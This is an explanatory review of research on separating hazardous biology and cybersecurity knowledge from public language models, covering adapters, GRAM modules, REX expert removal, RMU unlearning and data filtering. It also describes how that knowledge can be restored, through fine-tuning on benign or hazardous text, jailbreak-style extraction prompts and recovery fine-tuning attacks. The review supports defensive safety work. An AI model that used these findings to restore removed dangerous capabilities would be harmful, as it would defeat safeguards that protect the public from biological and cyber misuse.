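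*LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains much of this pattern. The company's researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning when the adapters covered the layers with most of the weights, especially the MLPs, and had enough capacity for the information in the data. An adapter that ran short of capacity kept learning, but it learned less from each further batch.

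Roland and colleagues met the first condition by attaching their adapters to the MLPs. For the second, we can make a rough calculation. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work showing that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that memorising a typical training set requires storing about 1 bit per token.

| | Virology adapter (Roland and colleagues) | Rank-256 adapter on code (Biderman and colleagues) |
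|---|---|---|
| **Weights in the adapter** | 49 million | about 640 million |
| **Capacity at 2 bits per weight** | 98 million bits | 1.3 billion bits |
| **Training text** | 40 million tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| **Information at 1 bit per token** | 40 million bits | 20 billion bits |

The virology adapter has enough capacity for its text, while the code adapter would need about 15 times the capacity it has. These estimates are crude. A small model predicts specialist papers poorly, so the virology text could contain several times as many bits as estimated, but a useful model doesn't have to memorise every sentence. The difference between the two cases is still large enough to explain why a gap appeared in one experiment but not the other.

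Newer work supports the estimate of 2 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight on a small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. It estimates that a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. Raising the rank adds capacity, though *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that larger adapters can store less per weight.

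So capacity doesn't necessarily rule out adapters for large subjects. By the same arithmetic, 2 billion tokens of virology would need up to 1 billion weights, which is a lot for a model with 7 billion weights but only 0.1% of a model with a trillion. Such an adapter might still learn the subject inefficiently. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA sometimes performs worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and that a higher rank doesn't help.

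How much an adapter learns also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that this gives the model only about 1 bit of information per attempt. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* tested this by planting secrets in the training data. An adapter trained on worked examples stored most of the bits in them, while one trained by reinforcement learning stored none. A virology adapter therefore has to learn its facts from documents or worked examples, and reinforcement learning can at most improve how the model uses them.

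### Several modules at once

A researcher who uses radiation to inactivate virus samples might need access to both virology and nuclear physics. With adapters, the obvious method is to add both changes to the same matrix:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

Each adapter learned to correct the base model without the other present. GRAM's modules never trained together either, so there was no obvious reason to expect them to combine any better. Roland and colleagues tested both methods by switching on all four modules of the 800M models.

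| Compute ratio on | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | Adapters, virology on | Adapters, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General text** | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.761 |
| **Virology** | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| **Cybersecurity** | off | 0.949 | off | 0.790 |
| **Nuclear physics** | off | 0.963 | off | 0.829 |
| **Lisp** | off | 0.843 | off | 0.844 |

GRAM's virology score fell slightly, within the margin of error, but the combination lowered its general score by 0.06. The adapters lost far more. Averaged over the four subjects, their score fell from 0.979 when each adapter ran alone to 0.811 when all four ran together, while GRAM's fell from 0.965 to 0.926. The exception was Lisp, where the two methods ended up level.

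The drop in performance on general text may be the worst part for users. Someone cleared for all four subjects would get a model noticeably worse at everyday work than the one a colleague cleared only for virology would get. The test covered models with one module and with all four, but not with two, so the drop for the radiation researcher is unknown, though probably smaller than with all four.

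A developer could avoid adding adapters together by choosing one for each question, but a question about how radiation damages a virus may need two. The developer could instead train a separate adapter for every combination of subjects. This is practical for four subjects, which have 11 combinations of two or more, because each adapter needs little training. But twenty subjects have 190 pairs, plus all the larger combinations.

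Roland and colleagues say they can't clearly explain why GRAM combines better. My guess is that training the core while modules are attached helps because the core can adjust to them, whereas the base under an adapter is frozen. They did not test this explanation.

Research on merging adapters offers other possible explanations. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) attributes the damage to changes that build up in the directions to which the base model is most sensitive. Merging independently trained ordinary LoRA adapters lowered performance by 20.24 points on average. Limiting how far each adapter could change those directions during training reduced the drop to 5.42 points. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) attributes part of the damage to adapters being free to write their changes anywhere in the model. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) locates the conflicts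 mainly in the final layers. These explanations are compatible, and none comes from a test of GRAM.

Training length also matters. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), adapters for an image model merged best after 64 to 128 training steps, depending on the merging method. Further training made each adapter about 1% more accurate alone but lowered the merged model's accuracy by 5% to 6% with most methods and by over 16% with one. If language models behave the same way, the long training that a large subject requires would make its adapter harder to combine with others. Higher ranks reduced the damage, which may help here because a large subject needs a high rank anyway.

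Roland and colleagues compared GRAM only with a plain sum of adapters, and there are better ways to combine them. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters into a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion weights. The simplest method lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming from 62.8% to 44.5%. Adding the adapters at half strength kept the mathematics score within a standard error of the original. However, a virologist using a half-strength adapter may also get less virology knowledge from the model.

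*LoRA on the Go* (2025) takes a more promising approach, in which the program weights each adapter by its relevance to the input. Unrelated adapters get a weight near zero, and interference was not a major problem in its experiments. Under access control, the program would choose only among adapters the user is cleared for. I expect the weighting would remove most of the loss on everyday text, where no sensitive adapter is relevant. It would help less with questions that need two subjects.

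### Prediction scores and useful answers

All the compute ratios measure how well a model predicts the next token. Better prediction usually goes with better performance on tasks, but a vetted virologist wants help designing an experiment or working out why one failed, and Roland and colleagues did not test that kind of help. A ratio of 1.0 means only that the full model matches the baseline. In the 800M experiment, the baseline was a small model trained on 40 million tokens of virology, and it would be of little use to a laboratory.

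The largest models in these experiments have 5 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues ran each method only once at the 2-billion and 5-billion sizes. They did not post-train any of the models, so the comparison covers text predictors, not assistants.

Post-training could favour either method. With an adapter, a developer could post-train the filtered base first and add the virology afterwards. But an adapter trained only on papers may make the assistant revert to writing papers instead of answering questions. The developer could add virology questions and answers to the adapter's training to prevent this. With GRAM, the developer would have to decide which modules are on during post-training and which weights it may change. If the post-training data includes virology questions and the core learns from them, some virology knowledge will end up in the public model.

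## Can the knowledge be moved out of a model that has already learned it?

GRAM modules and adapters on a filtered base both require a new pretraining run. Most existing models learned from whatever text their developers could collect, including virology papers, so those developers need a way to separate the hazardous knowledge after training. The fullest attempt so far is REX, which Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October 2026. They add new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model, train the model to use them for hazardous text, and delete them from the public version.

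The public model does far worse than the full model on WMDP questions, as intended. Deleting the experts accounts for only part of the difference. The rest comes from an unlearning step called RMU, and ordinary further training reverses much of its effect.

### How REX builds the module

Mixture-of-experts models suit this purpose because their layers already consist of separable blocks. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three open-weight models in the experiments, has 256 experts, each of them a small MLP. For every token, the router scores all the experts and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs:

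$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $r(x)$ is the list of scores, $K$ is 8, $E_i$ is expert $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight the router gives that expert. If a developer deletes an expert, the router chooses among the remaining experts.

Jin and colleagues add eight experts to every layer, and each starts as a copy of an existing one. To choose which to copy, they run the original model on the biology papers behind the WMDP questions and on educational web pages, and count how often the router picks each expert:

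$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}}$$

Suppose the router picks expert A for 30% of the tokens in biology papers and 28% of those in web pages, and expert B for 12% and 2%. Expert B is the better one to copy because its rates differ by 10 points, while expert A's differ by only 2. This method works only if hazardous text relies on particular experts. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for that in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They observed that the text a developer wants a model to forget often activates a few experts far more than other text does.

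Jin and colleagues keep the eight originals in the model but scale them down by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for biology tokens, and training would take much longer. Setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general abilities.

The next stage trains the expanded model on a mixture of hazardous and general text. For biology on Qwen3.5, this took 164 million tokens of papers and 109 million tokens of web pages. Attention, embeddings and the expert that every token passes through stay frozen. For the other experts, training uses a form of gradient routing in which biology papers can change only the copies and web pages can change only the originals. Both kinds of text can change the router. On web pages, the program sets the copies' scores to minus infinity before the router chooses, so it can pick only originals. The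 originals gradually lose their biology knowledge because nothing in this training maintains it.

In four of the six experiments, including biology on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the copies' learning rate to zero, so the copies learned nothing new. Although the researchers describe REX as relocating knowledge, it is closer to duplicating some experts and then letting the biology knowledge in the originals decay while the router learns to select the copies.

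### Two losses for the router

Jin and colleagues add two penalties to the usual training loss to teach the router where to send each kind of text. The mass loss depends on $\bar z$, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the copies. On Qwen3.5 it works out as follows:

$$\text{mass loss} = 6 \times (0.75 - \bar z) \quad \text{for hazardous text, if } \bar z \text{ is below } 0.75$$

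$$\text{mass loss} = \bar z - 0.02 \quad \text{for general text, if } \bar z \text{ is above } 0.02$$

The mass loss penalizes the router if it gives the copies less than 75% of the weight on biology papers or more than 2% on web pages, and is zero otherwise.

A copy could respect the 2% ceiling and still be among the eight chosen experts, with a tiny weight. The rank loss deals with this case:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big)$$

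Here $s_K$ is the score of the eighth-best original expert, $h_{\max}$ is the score of the best copy, and $\delta$ is 0.1. On general text, the best copy has to score at least 0.1 below the lowest-scoring original that is selected. This matters for vetted users because the full model runs without the mask that stopped the copies from processing web pages during training.

Training raised the copies' share of the routing weight on biology papers from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model. On cybersecurity texts, the share reached only 35–47%, probably because that collection is much smaller, with 7 million training tokens. The copies' share on general text was still above the target ceiling. On Intern-S2, a scientific model that Jin and colleagues also tested, it was 20.2%, ten times the ceiling.

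In an experiment on Intern-S2 with gradient masking alone, the full model scored 84.2% on the biology questions and 68.4% without its copies. With the complete method, the two scores were 79.4% and 64.3%. Removing the copies lowered the score by about 15 points in both cases, so the additions to gradient masking made the public model less knowledgeable without putting more of the knowledge into the module.

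### Removal, RMU and reassembly

Jin and colleagues then remove the copies and the parts of the router that score them, and save both for later. Without them, Qwen3.5 still scores 62.9% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test, compared with 83.2% for the original model. After correcting for guessing, its score is about two thirds of the original's. Jin and colleagues explain that some knowledge stays in the original experts and some in parts that this training never changes, such as attention.

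They remove more of it with RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, the method that Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP. RMU works on the numbers that pass between layers. It trains a few early layers to produce the same meaningless numbers whenever the text is about the hazardous subject:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\,\lVert \phi(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{std}}\,\lVert \phi(t) - \phi_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2$$

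Here $\phi(t)$ is the list of numbers for token $t$ at one chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push along it. The second term keeps the numbers for general text close to $\phi_{\text{ref}}(t)$, their values before RMU, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. After RMU, the later layers receive noise when the question is about a virus, but almost the same numbers as before when it is about cooking. Li and colleagues first tried calculating the direction by comparing how the model processes prompts that call it a novice or an expert at a subject, which is more complicated than picking a random direction.

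In REX, RMU changes the experts in only three early layers, out of 40 in Qwen3.5. Jin and colleagues then reattach the saved copies and post-train all the model's weights on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, with the life-science sets removed. Finally, they delete the copies again to make the public model.

### What the public model loses and the full model keeps

The third model in the experiments is the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The table shows WMDP scores in percent, and random guessing would score about 25%.

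| | Original | Full, before post-training | Public, before | Full, after post-training | Public, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5, biology** | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 81.7 | 42.8 |
| **Intern-S2, biology** | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 78.6 | 55.0 |
| **Gemma 4, biology** | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 76.4 | 41.3 |
| **Qwen3.5, cybersecurity** | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| **Intern-S2, cybersecurity** | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 55.8 | 29.8 |
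| **Gemma 4, cybersecurity** | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 45.1 | 34.0 |

The best result is for biology on Qwen3.5. Before post-training, deleting the module lowers the biology score from 80.8% to 32.4%. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, falls only from 80.1% to 77.2%. The original model scored 82.4% on MMLU, so the new model does slightly worse even with the module in place.

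Vetted users get most of the knowledge back. After post-training, the full models score 2.3 to 6.0 points below an ordinary model with the same post-training. The loss is small for biology but larger for cybersecurity, where the scores start lower. The full Gemma 4 scores 45.1% on cybersecurity against 51.1% for the ordinary version, a loss of almost a quarter of the ordinary version's margin over guessing.

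For biology, the result is weakest in Intern-S2. The public model's score rises back to 55.0% during post-training, even though the post-training data contained no life-science sets and Jin and colleagues deleted the module afterwards. Corrected for guessing, that score means the model can answer about 40% of the questions, compared with 78% for the original.

Jin and colleagues also checked that deleting random experts wouldn't have the same effect. On Intern-S2, before the RMU step, they left the copies in place and deleted eight randomly chosen originals from each layer. Over five repetitions, the average biology score was 78.9%, compared with 79.4% with nothing deleted and 64.3% without the copies. MMLU was about 82% either way, so the loss was specific to biology. But random experts are an easy comparison, because the router sends most biology tokens to the copies and very few to any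 eight random originals. A harder comparison would have been to delete the originals that the router uses most on biology papers, without any special training.

It is less clear how much of the knowledge is in the module. Deleting the copies from Qwen3.5 lowers its score on the biology questions by 18.9 points before the RMU step and by 48.4 points after it. Jin and colleagues take the larger figure as evidence that the knowledge is stored in the copies. But 37 of the public model's 40 layers are identical to those of the model that scored 62.9%, so the public model probably still contains much of the knowledge, but its other three layers scramble the signal. The copies in those three layers may restore the score partly by carrying biology tokens past the scrambled experts. Gemma 4 shows the same pattern for cybersecurity, where deleting the copies lowers the score by 1.5 points before RMU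 and 9.5 afterwards.

### The harmless biology that goes with it

Most of the loss in MMLU score comes from subjects close to the one removed. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but account for 57% to 75% of the loss in the three biology experiments. On Qwen3.5, the public model's score on these ten subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9% before post-training, while its score on everything else fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. A medical student would notice this drop, though it hardly changes the overall MMLU score. Post-training raised the score on the ten subjects to 72.8%.

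Cybersecurity follows the same pattern. Four computer-science subjects make up only 3% of the questions, and Qwen3.5's score on them fell from 81.8% to 58.5%.

RMU by itself does less of this damage on some models. When Jin and colleagues applied the same RMU step to the original Intern-S2 without removing any experts, the model kept 85.8% on the ten biology and health subjects, against 68.2% with REX. They argue that RMU alone suppresses answers to the hazardous questions but leaves the surrounding knowledge in place, whereas removing experts takes out both. Losing the surrounding knowledge may be a good sign for security, since an attacker could use it to rebuild the hazardous knowledge, but it also means the public loses biology that nobody meant to restrict. On Gemma 4, however, a separately tuned version of RMU caused almost the same loss as REX, leaving the model at 60.4% on the ten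 subjects, against 59.8% with REX.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured the same problem on other models. When they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on WMDP fell by 48% of its original value, and its accuracy on virology, college biology and computer security fell by 28%. The effect depended heavily on the model, and RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B in their tests.

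The training text is probably part of the cause, because nothing in REX's general text specifically represents the biology that the developer wants to keep. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing text for this purpose, but their method worked better with general encyclopaedia articles, because training on text too close to the hazardous subject made the model relearn it. They published the unused collections so that others could try them with later methods.

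The cybersecurity results also suggest that REX removes knowledge beyond what is in the documents it trains on. *SHRED* (2026) searched the collections of hazardous text for long words from the correct WMDP answers. It found at least one match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidences. REX still brought cybersecurity scores close to guessing.

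### How REX compares with unlearning

Jin and colleagues compared REX with RMU and eight other unlearning methods. All nine change the model's existing weights but not its structure. Gradient ascent, the crudest, reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the hazardous text. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on general text to limit the damage. WGA and SatImp adjust how strongly each token counts. CEU trains the model to predict anything except the correct next token. NPO and SimNPO treat hazardous text as answers that a user has rejected. PDU trains the model to assign about equal probability to every possible next token on hazardous text, while limiting how much worse it may get at general text.

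Several of these methods severely damaged the model's general abilities. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3.5's score to 25.0% on the biology questions, but also to 28.1% on MMLU and to zero on school mathematics. Jin and colleagues excluded any method that cut the score on at least one of four general tests by half or more. Before post-training, REX was within 5 points of the best remaining method in all six experiments and had the lowest WMDP score in three.

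In the base model, REX removes about as much knowledge as good unlearning does. The comparison leaves out methods designed for mixture-of-experts models, such as the one Xie and colleagues propose. Eight of the nine methods it includes trained the router along with everything else, and *GRIP* (2026) describes how this can change which experts the router selects. A method that protects the router might have done better.

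### What happens when someone trains the model further

Jin and colleagues claim that REX is the only method that keeps the knowledge removed after later training. On Qwen3.5, 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised the biology score from 44.1% to 78.3% in the model treated with RMU, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% in the model treated with REX.

The RMU model was trained as it stood, while the REX model had its module attached during training and Jin and colleagues removed it afterwards. They expect the router to send anything related to biology to the copies, so that removing the copies also removes what the model learns about it. A developer can do this before release, but an outsider who downloads the public model can't, because the developer has kept the module.

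As part of an experiment on what each step contributes, Jin and colleagues also tested the case that matters for outsiders. They fine-tuned the public model, as it was before post-training, on the same data but without the module. The table shows the biology scores before and after this fine-tuning.

| WMDP-Bio (%) | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
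| **REX's RMU step alone** | 41.6 → 78.8 | 33.3 → 81.0 | 48.5 → 71.5 |
| **REX, trained without the module** | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| **REX, trained with the module, then cut** | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

Training with the module attached helps the developer by 10 to 20 points on biology. When trained without it, the public model regains much of what it had lost, even when the life-science sets are removed from the data. Cybersecurity scores rebound less, to about 36% on all three models.

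For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the biology scores after this training almost exactly match the scores from before the RMU step, which were 62.9% and 64.3%. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid RMU, while the drop in score from removing the experts remained. Gemma 4 fits this explanation less well, since it scored 70.2% before RMU and 55.7% after the training. If the explanation is right, the lasting effect of REX on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 is a drop of about 20 points, from 83% to between 63% and 65%.

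REX still has some advantage when all the models are trained as they stand. On biology, it ends 5 to 13 points below the best unlearning method, a smaller gap than the 19.5 to 33.2 points Jin and colleagues report for the version trained with its module. On cybersecurity, it is 4 to 5 points better than the best unlearning method on two models and level with it on Gemma 4.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that Jin and colleagues applied the unlearning methods before post-training, which gave the knowledge a chance to return before release. A developer could instead apply them after post-training, as Li and colleagues did when they introduced their method and used it on finished chat models. This would avoid the rebound that the developer's own training causes, but it would not protect the model from anyone who trains it later.

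Training on harmless data is known to bring back unlearned knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that retraining on benign data restored the harmful abilities that unlearning had suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Training on sentences with the same grammatical form as the forgotten text changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten text itself, even when the sentences are about a different subject. This would explain why filtering the forgotten subject out of the fine-tuning data gives limited protection.

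Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune any REX model on hazardous text, as a determined outsider would, or train the post-trained public model any further after release. Results for RMU suggest that deliberate retraining would matter. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, a modest amount of retraining restored an average of 27 percentage points of accuracy across biology and cybersecurity. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) tested RMU on a smaller Llama model and found that more knowledge returned when a larger share of the retraining text was about the removed subject. An extra training stage after RMU reduced the recovery from both harmful and harmless text. Jin and colleagues could add such a stage to REX, but nobody has tested the combination.

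### Unlearning, distilling and routing

In 2025, Wybitul suggested another way to get modules out of an existing model. The developer first makes the model unlearn the sensitive subjects, then trains a new model, with a module for each subject, to imitate it. During this training, examples from a sensitive subject are allowed to change only that subject's module. Wybitul did not test the idea, but others have tested its first half.

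Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's predictions, matters here because the new model starts with fresh weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model, and a third model with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model's predictions. The bilingual model came to behave almost identically to the English-only model, but when both were fine-tuned on Korean, it learned the language much faster. The third model learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. The bilingual model's old weights had therefore retained knowledge of Korean that could not be seen in its behaviour.

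Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one therefore leaves much of the hidden knowledge behind, but it costs almost as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ runs from 0, which keeps the old weights, to 1, which replaces them entirely. Damaging the weights more gives more protection but requires more training to repair the model afterwards. In the tests on languages and arithmetic, the model damaged at the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as one trained on filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

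The result on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion weights, with $\alpha$ at 0.25. The method slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

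Wybitul's proposal would address REX's main weakness, which is that biology knowledge stays in the old weights. It doesn't specify what the modules would learn from. They couldn't learn virology from the unlearned model, so they would need the virology papers themselves or a copy of the original model. The proposal would also take much more compute. REX needed about 270 million tokens to build its biology module on Qwen3.5, while thorough distillation takes most of the compute of a new pretraining run. A developer might therefore prefer to start again with GRAM, unless labelling all the data is the main obstacle or the developer was going to distil the model anyway to make it cheaper to run.

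A developer could also distil REX's public model to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains in it. But the saved experts were copied from the old model and depend on its weights, so they probably wouldn't work with the new one. The developer would then have to retrain the module, which is a good reason to build it in during distillation, as Wybitul suggests.

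## Does the public model still hold the knowledge, and can it be put back?

REX has to take virology out of weights that have already learned it, and much of the knowledge stays behind. GRAM and adapters on a filtered base avoid most of this problem because the shared weights learn far less virology. The public model can still end up helping with virology in four ways. The labels can miss some virology papers, so the model learns from them during training. The model can infer the missing knowledge from the general science it keeps. Someone can also train the subject back into the model or paste the relevant papers into the prompt.

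It is much harder to prevent people from retraining the public model or pasting papers into its prompt when the model is open-weight. Retraining a small model already takes little compute, so the main obstacle is finding suitable text.

### What a fully ignorant model scores

Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio to measure what the public model still knows. In the experiment on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.77 on the four special topics with their modules off. A filtered model that had never trained on those topics scored 0.78, because it could predict most of their words from what it had learned from other stories. GRAM's score therefore does not mean that 77% of the knowledge was still there.

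The filtered model's score, $r_0$, is therefore the natural zero point. A rough measure of what remains in a model with ratio $r$ is

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{r - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

By this measure, GRAM kept no knowledge of the special topics. When the shared weights learned from every special batch, the score with the modules off was 0.89, and about half of the special-topic knowledge remained.

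An average over all words also hides which words the model predicts worse. Roland and colleagues looked at the loss on each token of a sentence about dormant herpes virus. With the virology module off, the loss rose sharply on a few words, such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly changed on the grammatical words between them. A virologist depends on those few words, so a modest drop in the ratio can mean a large loss of useful knowledge.

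GRAM without its alien module and the base model without its alien adapter both still write fluent stories that make sense and contain no aliens. In the story about Samuel and the strange whirring sound, GRAM has him look out of the window and see tiny robots working in the fields, while the base model has him find a time machine.

### Documents that slip past the labels

Most of the GRAM experiments assume that every document has a correct label. A real pretraining collection has hundreds of millions of documents, and no classifier labels them all correctly. To see how much this matters, Roland and colleagues deleted the labels from half of the training data and trained three models with 400 million weights for each method.

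For data filtering and for LoRA adapters, they treated everything without a label as general text, so the base model trained on half of the virology papers. For GRAM, they switched on all four modules for each unlabelled batch and updated every weight. They then removed the modules and measured the public model:

| Compute ratio on | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **GRAM** | 0.96 | 0.60 |
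| **Data filtering** | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| **LoRA adapters** | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Filtering and adapters score the same because turning the adapters off leaves only the filtered base model. If the filtering is poor, the base therefore already has the knowledge that the adapter is meant to restrict. In a separate test with full labels, a base model with 200 million weights scored 0.61 on the removed subjects. If a model without that knowledge would score about the same here, filtering lost about 60% of its effect when half the labels were missing, while GRAM lost almost none.

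The proposed explanation is absorption, the tendency of a specialised module to take up most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on its subject. When the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the virology module's neurons respond strongly, while those in other modules mostly do not. A neuron's outgoing weights change in proportion to how active it is, so the virology module probably receives a large part of the update. Roland and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly.

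The experiment was easier than real use in one respect, because the program knew which batches had no label. A classifier that misses a virology paper usually marks it as general text. GRAM then trains the shared weights on the paper, nearly always with the virology module off, so the module has almost no chance to absorb its content. To get the benefit, a developer would have to treat every document its classifier is unsure about as unlabelled.

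It also isn't clear how much performance vetted users lose under this arrangement. To make it work, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the width of the ordinary MLP to 1.25%, and they measured only the public model. A module an eighth as wide may perform poorly on virology.

### Teaching the subject back with a small budget

Researchers use recovery fine-tuning to test whether the weights still hold knowledge that the model doesn't show. They train the public model on the withheld subject and see how much of the knowledge comes back.

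Roland and colleagues first did this with the story models, using about 33,000 tokens from each removed topic. They included MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all next tokens on text about the removed topic.

| Compute ratio on removed topics | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Data filtering** | 0.78 | 0.87 |
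| **GRAM** | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| **LoRA adapters** | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| **Fine-tuned copies** | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| **MaxEnt** | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Retraining raised the ratio by 0.08 to 0.09 for the first four methods and by 0.14 for MaxEnt. An outsider who retrains a model that never saw the topic reaches 0.87, so the retraining text alone is enough to reach that ratio. MaxEnt reaches 0.98, and the difference must come from knowledge that was already in its weights. GRAM ended level with filtering. The adapters' base model stopped training early and is worse at all stories, so their low scores aren't evidence of better removal.

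GRAM's result depends on how often the shared weights learn from special text. In the table, they learn from 30% of the special batches. The retrained public model reached 0.78 when the shared weights learned from none of these batches, and 0.97, about the same as MaxEnt, when they learned from all of them. A developer who raises this setting to improve the full model therefore also makes the public model easier to retrain.

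Filtering, GRAM and adapters again held up well with virology and the other real subjects at 800 million weights, and retraining again mostly reversed MaxEnt. But the retraining sample was only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, which is a few novels' worth of text and 1.3% of what the ordinary model had trained on. Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited attacker.

### Deep Ignorance and a larger budget

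The best evidence on larger attacks comes from filtered models without modules. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for keywords that a language model drew up from 24,453 biology papers, the same WMDP collection that Jin and colleagues use in REX. Documents with at least two of these keywords go on to a small classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples. The classifier lets through harmless documents, such as advice to cover your mouth when you cough. The filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

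The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes everything the keywords catch, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a final phase that uses more specialist text. The weak version does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removes about 5%. Neither version noticeably lowered performance outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with the WMDP biology questions and with a harder format in which the model doesn't see the four options side by side, so it can't pick the right one by elimination. In the harder format, the filtered models scored at chance, and prompts designed to draw out hidden knowledge, including optimised strings of nonsense, had little success. This supports the argument that a jailbreak has little to extract from such a model.

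They then trained the models further on papers from the same biology collection. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. REX's public model did much worse than the filtered models, since harmless fine-tuning undid most of its unlearning step.

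Ten thousand steps is 300 million tokens, only 0.06% of what the models originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Their models also had little of this knowledge to begin with. Even the unfiltered one answered only about 50% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, or a third after correcting for guessing. These results don't show whether filtering would hold up as well in a model that, without filtering, could answer most of the questions.

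The attack in *Deep Ignorance* uses 300 million tokens, almost 600 times as many as the one in Roland and colleagues' test of virology. GRAM resisted the smaller attack as well as filtering did, but this is weak evidence that it would also match filtering against the larger one. In the 800M model, the shared weights learned from half of the virology batches, and any traces of that knowledge too faint to matter after half a million tokens of training might still help an attacker who can use 300 million.

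### A much lower estimate

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and their filtered models recovered far sooner. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages and trained models of four sizes on the rest. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

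| PubMed tokens needed (millions) | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1.03B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filtering** | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Filtering, then RMU** | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| **Filtering with suppression** | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

With filtering alone, the largest model needed 100,000 tokens, about the length of one novel. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* was 300 million, but the two experiments measured different things. Neither of Glarou and Jaggi's models had trained on many research papers, so the filtered one could probably catch up with the unfiltered one largely by learning how papers are written. Answering biology questions, as in *Deep Ignorance*, requires specific facts, which take longer to learn. The lower figure is still a useful warning that a safeguard can look strong or weak depending on the test.

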